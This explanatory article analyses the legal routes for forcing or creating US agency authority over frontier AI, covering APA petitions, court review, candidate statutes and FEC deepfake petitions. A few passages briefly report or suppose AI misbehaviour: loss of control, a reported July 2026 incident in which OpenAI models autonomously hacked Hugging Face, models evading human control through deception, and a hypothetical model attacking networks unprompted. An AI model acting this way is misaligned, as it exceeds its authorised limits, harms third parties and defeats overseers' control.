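# When US agencies say AI risks fall outside their powers: the legal routes to force or create authority

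## How agencies get their power, and how they refuse to use it

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can limit air pollution because the Clean Air Act authorizes it to, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can police stockbrokers under securities laws from the 1930s. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. So when someone asks an agency to act on a risk from one of these models, its officials can answer that their statute does not cover that risk. A harm falls into a jurisdiction gap when no agency's statute covers it, or when every agency says its own statute does not.

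Agencies need delegated authority for small acts as well as large ones. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Under section 555(c), an agency may not demand a report or carry out an inspection unless a law authorizes it. A regulator with a reasonable worry about a new model can therefore ask the developer for test results, but cannot compel the developer to hand them over without such a law.

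Different AI risks fall to different agencies. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, deals mainly with national security, specifically models that help terrorists or hostile states acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) add loss of control, which means AI systems acting in ways their developers did not intend and may be unable to stop. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, members of Congress cited a roughly similar incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI models had inadvertently and autonomously hacked the AI startup Hugging Face.

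*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported on a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. A consumer protection agency might consider this kind of harm to users its responsibility and still be unable to help with bioweapons.

People disagree about how large the gap in existing law is. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum surveys many statutes that might support parts of a licensing system for frontier models, but its short answer on whether they could support the whole system is "no". ARI goes further, saying that no law on the books, including the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. President Trump takes the opposite view, writing in September 2026, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (quoted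 in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Londono (2026), writing from a libertarian perspective in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?*, worries that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. In June 2026 the administration used an export order to restrict the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models, so the government has some means of stopping a particular company on national security grounds. Most people who complain of a gap want something much broader, a standing duty on every developer to test its models and fix any problems found.

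### Four kinds of refusal

An agency can turn down a request in four ways, and the petitioner's lawyer has to work out which one has happened before deciding what to file. The agency can reply that it has no power over the matter. It can accept that it has the power, or leave that question open, and decline to use it now, usually because other work comes first. It can fail to respond. Or it can give up a power that the government once claimed.

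The withdrawal of a claimed power is the least familiar of these, but something close to it has already happened in AI policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to direct the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training runs, security measures and safety test results. Commerce was demanding these reports by late January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI memorandum. President Trump revoked the order a year later, which ended the program without settling whether the Act had ever authorized it.

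Each kind of refusal meets a different legal test, and a win is worth something different in each case.

| The refusal | What a court asks | What a successful challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| "We have no power" | Does the statute, on its best reading, cover the matter? | A fresh decision by the agency, which may still decline to act |
| "We have power but will not use it now" | Did the agency give adequate reasons that address this request? | An order to reconsider or explain |
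| Silence | Has the agency taken unreasonably long? | An order to decide, with the content left to the agency |
| Withdrawal of a power once claimed | Is the new reading of the statute right, and did the agency justify the change? | Sometimes the old rule back in force, if there was a rule |

Agencies often argue both that they lack a power and that they would not use it if they had it. EPA did this with greenhouse gases in the dispute that became *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). An agency's lawyers have good reason to add the second ground, because courts review it much less strictly.

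### What the APA gives a petitioner

Section 553(e) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires every agency to give an "interested person" the right to petition it to issue, amend, or repeal a rule. The petitioner does not have to be a company that the agency regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* calls the mechanism "arguably underused". Some statutes add their own petition rights, including several environmental laws noted in EPA's *Administrative Petitions for Rulemaking*.

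Section 553, including its right to petition, does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". This exception matters more for AI than for most subjects because several of the powers that the Institute for Law & AI memorandum ranks as most promising, including export controls, are national security powers. The agencies with the most usable authority may therefore be the least obliged to take petitions.

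Section 555 governs how an agency responds to a petition. Under 555(b), the agency must conclude the matter "within a reasonable time", with due regard for the convenience and necessity of the parties, but the section sets no number of days. Under 555(e), the agency must give prompt notice if it denies the petition. It must also briefly state its grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one.

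Section 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the court's powers. If the agency has stayed silent, section 706(1) requires the court to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If the agency has made a decision, section 706(2) requires the court to set it aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", or if it goes beyond the agency's statutory authority. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave adequate reasons. The limit on statutory authority mostly helps companies that want to strike down a rule. A petitioner whose request the agency has refused will usually rely on the arbitrary-and-capricious test or on the words "not in accordance with law".

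A recent case unrelated to AI, the D.C. Circuit's *Thrivent Financial for Lutherans v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), shows most clearly how these provisions work in practice. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency decisions. Thrivent, which sells insurance and securities, petitioned the SEC in December 2021 to remove or amend three arbitration rules. Eleven months later, still without an answer, it asked the court for mandamus, an order that an official perform a duty the law requires. The court refused in January 2023. Thrivent asked again in October 2024, and in March 2025, while that request was pending, the SEC denied the petition in a three-paragraph letter.

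The SEC's letter denied the petition, saying that its staff and money were going to other matters and that arbitration was not on its agenda. "That is a truism, not a reason," Judge Patricia Millett wrote for the court in July 2026. The SEC could have sent the same letter to any petitioner about anything. The court found the denial arbitrary and capricious and remanded it, which means the SEC must reconsider the decision or explain it. The court declined to order a new rule, and said the SEC might still be able to deny the petition because of limited resources if it explained itself properly.

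Thrivent took four years and seven months to win a better explanation. It filed before ChatGPT existed, and an AI petitioner on the same timetable would end up arguing about models no longer in use.

The standard is also easy for a careful agency to meet. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the SEC's letter with EPA's refusal to list coal mines as a source of air pollution, which the court had upheld in 2014. EPA had described its staff and budget limits in detail, listed the rules courts had already ordered it to write, and explained that it was dealing with larger sources of emissions first. An agency that did the same for AI would probably win. The petitioner's best counterargument is that the danger is serious. The court repeated an earlier holding that when a petition exposes "a plausible life-and-death safety concern", the agency's response must reasonably address it. Petitions about bioweapons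 or loss of control should be able to rely on this holding if the petitioner can show the concern is plausible.

A challenger has a stronger case when an agency refuses to act because it says it lacks the power, but winning may not produce a rule. In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit recalls *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1975), in which it struck down a denial because the commission had wrongly concluded that it lacked jurisdiction. The court expressly left the commission free to make no rule. Courts very rarely order an agency to begin a rulemaking. The footnote's example is a 1971 pesticide case in which the statute required the agency to start proceedings whenever there was a substantial question about a product's safety.

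No provision specifically governs an agency's withdrawal of a claim to power, and the outcome depends a good deal on the form in which the agency first made the claim. If the agency adopted a rule, it must repeal it through another rule, and the repeal must survive review under section 706(2) like any other decision. If the claim rested on an executive order or a letter, there may be nothing for a court to restore. A court can still hold an agency to its earlier written findings. In *Farmworker Justice Fund v. Brock* (1987), the Secretary of Labor had proposed a rule, then announced nine years later that there would be none. The D.C. Circuit ordered the Secretary to act because the department itself had found the rule necessary. In *Thrivent* the court stressed that this circumstance is narrow.

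### Who decides what the statute means

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was "permissible", even if the judges would have read the statute differently. This also helped agencies that denied having power over new technology, because old statutes are nearly always silent about it. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

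The case concerned a 2020 rule that required some Atlantic herring boats to pay for the government-certified observers they carried. The fisheries agency estimated that this could cost up to $710 a day and cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. The fisheries statute provided for such payments in three other settings but did not mention Atlantic herring. The D.C. Circuit found some ambiguity there and deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the case back. It relied on section 706, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law" and provides for no deference on them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a statute has a single best meaning and that no other reading is permissible. According to the Court's official summary, a question about the scope of an agency's own power is "perhaps the occasion on which abdication in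 favor of the agency is least appropriate".

The herring fishermen were challenging an agency that claimed too much power. But section 706 doesn't distinguish between an agency that reads its statute too broadly and one that reads it too narrowly, so the Court's reasoning should apply equally to an agency that says it has no power over AI. A petitioner who gets that answer can now ask a judge to interpret the statute independently.

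Courts may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute. The Supreme Court said that readings which date from the statute's enactment and have stayed consistent since may be especially useful. An agency that claimed a power under one president and disclaims it under the next is therefore in a weaker position, because it has held neither reading consistently. A court can still adopt the newer reading if the judges think it is the best one.

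*Loper Bright* can both help and hurt people who want oversight of AI. An agency that boldly reads an old statute to cover frontier models gets no deference either, and it may also face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for certain powers of vast economic and political significance. The decision also doesn't turn every dispute into a question of law. Where a statute tells an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", the best reading may be that Congress left the choice to the agency, in which case the court only enforces the limits of that discretion and checks the agency's reasoning. *Loper Bright* also does little to help challengers when an agency declines to act for now. Thrivent invoked it, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not change the analysis.

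### The routes in order

A petitioner first looks for a statute that some agency could plausibly use, and for anything the agency has already said about its reach, then petitions the agency for a rule. If the agency does not answer, the petitioner can sue over the delay; if it refuses, the petitioner can challenge the refusal. Either suit may fail before a judge considers the statute. The plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. If the petitioner asked the agency to pursue a particular company, the agency can also invoke enforcement discretion, its freedom to choose its cases. If the agency does issue a rule, AI developers can sue to challenge it.

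The states do not get their authority from Congress, so a petitioner can turn to them at any point. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. The main federal threat to state action is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

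Congress could close the gap directly, but it is the hardest body to persuade to act. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call found no AI safety bill with enough support to advance. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londono (2026) saw an appetite for regulation among members of the new Congress. Any bill would still have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

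## Which existing statutes could reach a frontier AI model

Before filing, a petitioner has to find a statute that fits the harm. In many statutes that might seem to cover AI, a single word in the definitions, such as "consumer" or "foreign," can exclude the case.

### A test of fit

Whether a statute could reach a frontier AI model depends on what objects it covers, what harm Congress wanted to prevent, what officials can order under it, and when their power begins.

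When an agency's power begins matters more for AI than for most products, because an AI model can pose risks before it is sold. A developer can train a model and use it internally long before anyone outside can. The developer may later release the model, for example by publishing its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), sell access to it, or do neither. At any time after training, thieves could steal the weights or the developer could lose control of the model. An agency whose power begins at sale cannot act on either risk before then.

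The table gives short answers for the main candidates. Export control law has its own section below.

| Statute | Object | Harm | What officials can order | Earliest moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information held by "any person" | Weak defense industry | Reports, records, inspections, testimony | Before training |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Contracts, materials, services, facilities | Weak defense industry | Priority for government orders, allocation of supplies | Training, through chips and data centers |
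| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Dealings with a foreign interest | Emergency arising largely abroad | Investigation, conditions, bans | When a foreign party is involved |
| Commerce's technology supply-chain rules | Technology from a foreign adversary | Threats to national security | Conditions, bans | Import or use in the US |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Certain devices that emit radio waves | War or national emergency | Closure or seizure | Any time after a presidential proclamation |
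| Communications Act, general powers | Communication by wire or radio | Poor or abusive communications service | Licenses, duties on carriers | When someone offers a service or makes a call |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Business practices | Injury to consumers, or deception | An end to the practice, settlement terms | When injury is likely |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | A "consumer product" | Death, injury, illness | Standards, recalls, bans | Production for consumers |
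| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A medical "device" | Unsafe or ineffective treatment | Review before sale, recalls | Clinical testing |

### Two surveys from 2024

By mid-2024, two groups had reviewed existing statutes for powers that could apply to frontier AI. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, ranks the candidates by relevance, which reflects how useful each power would be and how likely an administration is to use it. The Defense Production Act comes first and export controls second. Emergency powers over foreign commerce, conditions on federal funding and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also rank as promising. Foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons rank lower. The memorandum does not estimate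 the chances of surviving a lawsuit, because too much would depend on how an agency used the power.

The memorandum has proved a good forecast of which powers a president would use. The administration threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026 and used export controls against it in June. The forecast was less accurate about the purpose, since the administration made the February threat to get an AI model with fewer restrictions.

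The other survey came from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024) lists more than 80 actions that the executive branch could take without Congress. Most of its examples concern organizations that use AI on other people, such as employers that monitor staff and agencies that compile credit scores. Further up the supply chain, regulators could designate the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important to financial markets, which would put them under Federal Reserve supervision. Even then, the Federal Reserve would be guarding against a financial collapse, not against a dangerous model that posed no threat to banks. Klarman and Conner concede that all these actions together would not be enough.

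The two surveys overlap on federal contracts. Courts generally let a president attach conditions to contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The memorandum calls this a lenient standard and suggests a clause that would bar a contractor from releasing an advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up government work. To discourage this, the government could also forbid its contractors to deal with developers that ignore the conditions. The memorandum considers this further step novel but likely to be upheld.

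The Trump administration has since used contract terms in the opposite direction. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that, within 180 days, all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use." That conflicted with Anthropic's contract, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The president can influence developers through procurement, but a petitioner can't control how he uses that influence.

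### The Defense Production Act

Two parts of the Defense Production Act matter for AI. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", that is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department. The power does not depend on a product, a sale or a foreign party, so it covers a wider range of AI activity than any other statute in the table. The main limit is that the information has to serve the Act, which is about whether American industry can support the "national defense". Congress has widened the definition of that phrase several times, and it now includes homeland security.

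Title I lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, require a company to accept an order, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. The memorandum describes how an administration might build a partial licensing system from these powers. The administration could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order other developers to put different work ahead of dangerous models. No administration has tried anything like this. Rozenshtein says that agencies routinely put their orders first, but that the powers to compel contracts and allocate goods are largely untested. Accounts of the recent use of these broader powers conflict. The memorandum says no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, while Rozenshtein says both the Trump and Biden administrations used the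 broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

The February 2026 dispute nearly produced a test case. Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Rozenshtein thought the Act's reach depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, it could point to the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, that would look much more like a demand for a new product, and Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that if Congress meant to make companies supply unfamiliar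 products, the Act should say so clearly.

No court ruled on the question. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to a supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban. People who want more oversight of AI could gain or lose from a broad reading of "upon such conditions". If the phrase lets the Pentagon strip safety limits from a service, a later president could also use it to impose them.

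### The reporting rule Commerce proposed in 2024

The only attempt to impose a general reporting duty on frontier developers was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which relied on section 705. The duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

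Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Two kinds of activity would trigger the duty to report:

- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations, or planning one within six months;
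- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, or planning to do so within six months.

Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the second threshold would reach the first threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters run below their maximum, so they would take longer.

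Developers would notify BIS four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice due in April would cover everything planned up to mid-October. BIS would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing, and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would cover the developer's training plans, how it protects the training process and the weights, who owns and holds the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

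BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the survey. This burden was small, but the government would also have gotten little in return. Developers would have had to report the results of safety tests they had chosen to run, but the rule would not have required them to run any. Nor would it have given BIS the power to stop a training run because of the results.

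Because the Act is about the defense industry, BIS had to defend a safety rule as a survey of industrial capacity. Its argument was still reasonable. BIS said that makers of military equipment would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know how many companies could produce such models, whether the models were reliable, and how well they would resist attack. It also said that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries using them.

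Critics attacked both the rule's legal basis and its design. Some said the Act is for increasing production, not restricting it, or that AI was not a national emergency. The memorandum considers both arguments weak, and the first seems especially weak because the rule restricted nothing. Its own concern is that the rule was novel. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994, whereas this rule would have collected reports indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 to gather industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. On the design, Omaar (2024), writing for a technology policy think tank in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds. Computing power, unlike a model's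 abilities, is easy to measure before the model exists, but a developer that reached the same abilities with less computing would have had nothing to report.

Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024. It was still pending when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The order was one of the proposal's cited authorities and the source of most of its questions, so little was left to finalize. Section 705 did not change, and BIS still uses it for ordinary surveys. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to industrial 3D printing.

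A future president could therefore order the same reports again, provided the Act is in force. Congress let it lapse from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and has since renewed it for short periods. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lasts only until December 11, 2026. It was part of a stopgap spending act that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A bill to overhaul the Act is also before Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes it.

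The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections of the act that would survive another lapse, which include section 708 but not section 705. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defense with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for acting on those agreements. Nobody can compel an AI developer to join, but the memorandum suggests that developers could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even slow down.

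### Emergency and supply-chain powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" a wide range of transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The emergency must arise "in whole or in substantial part outside the United States". The Act gives the president strong power over dealings with foreigners. The memorandum suggests that the government could make a foreign developer meet safety conditions before selling its model to Americans, or make an American developer pass an evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But the Act exempts "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count as either. The government must also account for the Supreme Court's decision against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied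 on IEEPA.

Biden's 2023 order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as well as the Defense Production Act. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed an IEEPA rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreign deals that could lead to the training of a model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal drew much less opposition than the reporting duty on developers, according to the memorandum, perhaps because its targets were foreign. It relied on a national emergency declared in a separate 2015 order on foreign cyberattacks, so the revocation of Biden's order in 2025 did not cancel that declaration.

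Commerce's supply-chain rules for information and communications technology are also based on IEEPA. They stem from a 2019 executive order and let the department block or restrict technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct. Commerce could use them to keep a Chinese model out of American networks, but they do not cover a model that an American company develops in the United States.

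After dropping the Defense Production Act threat, Hegseth turned to the Pentagon's own supply-chain powers, which limit what the government and its contractors buy. Lawfare argued that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk went beyond the statute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* similarly noted that Congress designed the statutes for foreign threats such as China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky. Both objections would apply equally if an administration used the designation to punish a developer for poor safety practices.

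In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or seize certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Most computers emit some, so one could argue that the section covers a data center. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The government would have to persuade a court that servers running a language model meet that description, perhaps because the model can help someone navigate. The memorandum says no president has ever used section 606(c) and rates its use for AI as unlikely, which seems right.

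### Consumer, medical and communications law

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It is the most flexible of the consumer statutes because it covers conduct as well as products. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The FTC could easily bring a deception case against a developer that advertised safety tests it had not run.

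For unsafe models more generally, the memorandum cites the FTC's record on data security. The agency sued companies one at a time, arguing that failing to protect customers' data was an unfair practice. Most cases settled, with the company agreeing to specific security measures and outside audits. In several cases, the company had to delete models developed from illegally collected data. The FTC could try to establish AI safety duties in the same way. It could even pursue a developer whose model criminals use to deceive people, on the theory that the developer supplied the means.

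This approach is slow, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. It also suits fraud by chatbot, which is close to the FTC's usual work, much better than it suits a terrorist using a model to help design a pathogen. Commentators quoted in the memorandum call section 5 an "awkward tool" for such risks. Separately, section 6(b) lets the FTC demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Unlike section 705, this power doesn't expire next week, and it may be the best alternative for a petitioner who mainly wants facts.

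The Consumer Product Safety Act gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission stronger remedies, but over a narrower range of things. A "consumer product" is an "article" that a company makes or distributes for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's personal use, in places such as a home or school. A companion robot with a chatbot inside clearly qualifies. A chatbot running in a data center is much less clearly an "article", even if people use it at home. The Commission can also address only risks of death, physical injury and illness, which might include a chatbot that encourages self-harm but would not include one that helps thieves steal from bank accounts.

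Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require proof of safety and effectiveness before a company sells certain products, which is close to what advocates of AI licensing want. To be covered, an AI model would have to be part of a "device", which the Act defines as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention, or intended to affect the body. Coverage therefore depends largely on the product's intended use. The FDA can regulate software sold to detect tumors in X-rays, including any frontier model built into it, but the same model probably falls outside the definition if its developer sells it as a general assistant and makes no medical claims, even if many users ask it about their symptoms. In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition by excluding some health software, such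 as programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle.

The Communications Act gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) general authority over interstate and foreign "communication by wire or radio". The FCC's strongest powers are over carriers, which transmit what a customer sends "without change in the form or content". A chatbot produces new content in reply, so it fits more naturally under the Act's definition of an "information service", which begins with a capability for "generating" information. The Act largely exempts those services from the duties it puts on carriers. The FCC has stronger authority over particular uses of AI on the telephone network, because the Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but that restriction applies to the call and not to the model that produced the voice.

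### A hacking model that never leaves the company

Suppose an American developer has trained a model that can break into hardened computer networks. The developer does not sell or release the model, but its engineers use it to write software and do research. Officials worry that spies will steal the weights, or that the model will attack somebody else's network without instructions.

Most of the statutes fail quickly:

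- The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act fails on "intended", since the developer has no medical purpose.
- The Consumer Product Safety Act fails on "consumer", since no consumer can buy or use the model.
- The FCC's powers over carriers fail on "service", since the developer offers none to the public.
- Section 606(c) fails on "navigational aid".
- Commerce's supply-chain rules fail on "foreign adversary".
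- IEEPA fails on "outside the United States". A foreign shareholder might give the president an argument that a foreign national has an interest in the model, but the emergency itself would still have arisen in an American data center. The answer could change if officials had evidence that a foreign government was trying to steal it.

The FTC Act is a closer call. The developer's security practices are "in or affecting commerce", and the FTC can act before an injury occurs if it shows that one is "likely". The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would help the agency show that this kind of accident is more than speculation. But the injury must be to "consumers". In the data security cases the victims were usually the company's own customers, and here they would be strangers whose hospital or bank the model might attack. A court could accept that, but it would have to extend the data security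 theory a long way. A deception claim would be simpler if the developer had told the public that it had no such model.

Title I of the Defense Production Act covers a frontier model's data center as a "facility" and perhaps the model's work as a "service". The president may "allocate" facilities, but telling a company to stop using its own model isn't clearly an allocation. An order giving the Pentagon priority use of the data center would be easier to defend, though it would limit the company's use of the model only as a side effect.

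Section 705 does reach the model. If the 2024 rule had been in force, a developer planning to start a large enough training run in June would have listed it in its April notice and answered BIS's questions within 30 days of receiving them, possibly before training began. After training, BIS could have asked for the results of any hacking tests and for details of how the company protected the weights. But section 705 only lets officials "obtain" information, so they would need another law to do anything about the model.

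A petitioner also can do little to force the government to use this power. Section 705 lets the president decide, "in his discretion", what information is needed. A separate section of the Act exempts regulations issued under the Act from the APA's rulemaking provisions, which include the right to petition. The petitioner can still ask Commerce to act, but probably could not sue over the reply.

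## What US agencies have said when asked to regulate AI

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, has left an unusually full record of how an agency turns down a request about AI. In 2023 and 2024 it dealt with two petitions about deepfakes, AI-generated images, audio or video of real people doing or saying things they never did. Frontier models might cause much greater harm than deepfakes, but a petition about them would raise the same question of whether the ordinary words of an old statute cover a new technology.

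### Two petitions about deepfake ads

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, filed the first petition in May 2023, just after the Republican National Committee answered President Biden's reelection announcement with an AI-generated video of the disasters a second term would supposedly bring. In June, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released fake images of Donald Trump hugging his former medical adviser, Anthony Fauci.

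Public Citizen wanted the FEC to confirm that a ban in the Federal Election Campaign Act covers deepfakes. The ban forbids candidates and their agents to "fraudulently misrepresent" themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The same section also bars anyone from posing as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money.

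On June 22, 2023, the six commissioners of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) split 3-3 on whether to invite public comments on a petition to regulate deepfake campaign ads, so the FEC took no action. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, said that the FEC had no power over such ads and had already asked Congress for more (Roll Call, *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*, 2023). He added that petitioners "should take this up with Congress" (Evers-Hillstrom, *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*). Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, also doubted that the FEC had jurisdiction, but she voted to take comments because they might help the FEC or Congress. Ellen Weintraub, another Democrat, pointed out that commenters often address jurisdiction (Gersony, *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*, 2023), so the tie also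 kept the FEC from hearing arguments about its own power.

The FEC as a body had taken no position on whether it had the legal power to act, though the June vote looks like a refusal for lack of power and Gersony's headline treated it as one. One commissioner from each party had doubted the agency's power, but the two voted on opposite sides. The Republicans had also objected to a technical omission in the petition.

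Public Citizen filed again on July 13, believing it had dealt with the omission and the objection about jurisdiction, according to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023). In August the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments, although the statute had not changed. They received more than 2,000, including some from members of Congress and party committees. Filing again takes little effort and can work for a petitioner who loses on a tie or a technicality.

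The second petition asked for a narrow rule applying the existing penalties to candidates or their agents who misrepresented other candidates through "deliberately false AI-generated content". Ads would be exempt if they carried a clear notice that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real.

### Two readings of "fraudulent misrepresentation"

Both sides accepted that a candidate may not impersonate a rival's campaign, but they disagreed about whether a fake video of the rival does that.

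Public Citizen (2023) argued that a candidate who fabricates a rival's words is speaking "for" the rival. Suppose candidate Jones hands out a leaflet claiming that candidate Smith thinks the sun revolves around the earth. Voters know the claim comes from Jones, and Smith can correct it. If Jones instead posts a realistic fake video of Smith saying so, voters believe they have heard it from Smith. A disclaimer corrects that belief if it states that the video is fake, but not if it states only that Jones posted it.

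Public Citizen then applied a 2018 test from Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner who read the statute fairly narrowly. The test requires a false impression of who is speaking, no disclosure that would correct it, a message that a reasonable person would believe, and an intent to deceive. The group said that a deceptive deepfake meets all four conditions.

On the narrower reading, the statute forbids only false claims about who is behind a message. The Republican National Committee applied this reading to the DeSantis images. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the committee's comment argued that the campaign had not broken the law because it had not impersonated Trump or claimed to act for him.

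In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, Cooksey used the FEC's past cases to defend the narrow reading. In one case, a Republican congressional campaign mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The campaign identified itself as the sender only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law because it had disguised the source. In another case, a satirical mailer falsely attributed statements to a candidate, but the FEC found no violation because a disclaimer identified the real sender. By that logic, a candidate who posts a deepfake under his own name does not violate this section. Cooksey thought such a video was closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

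More precedent supports the narrow reading. But none of the FEC's past cases involved AI, as Cooksey himself noted, and a satirical mailer does not convince voters that they have watched the candidate speak. Public Citizen's distinction between the leaflet and the video is therefore still a serious argument.

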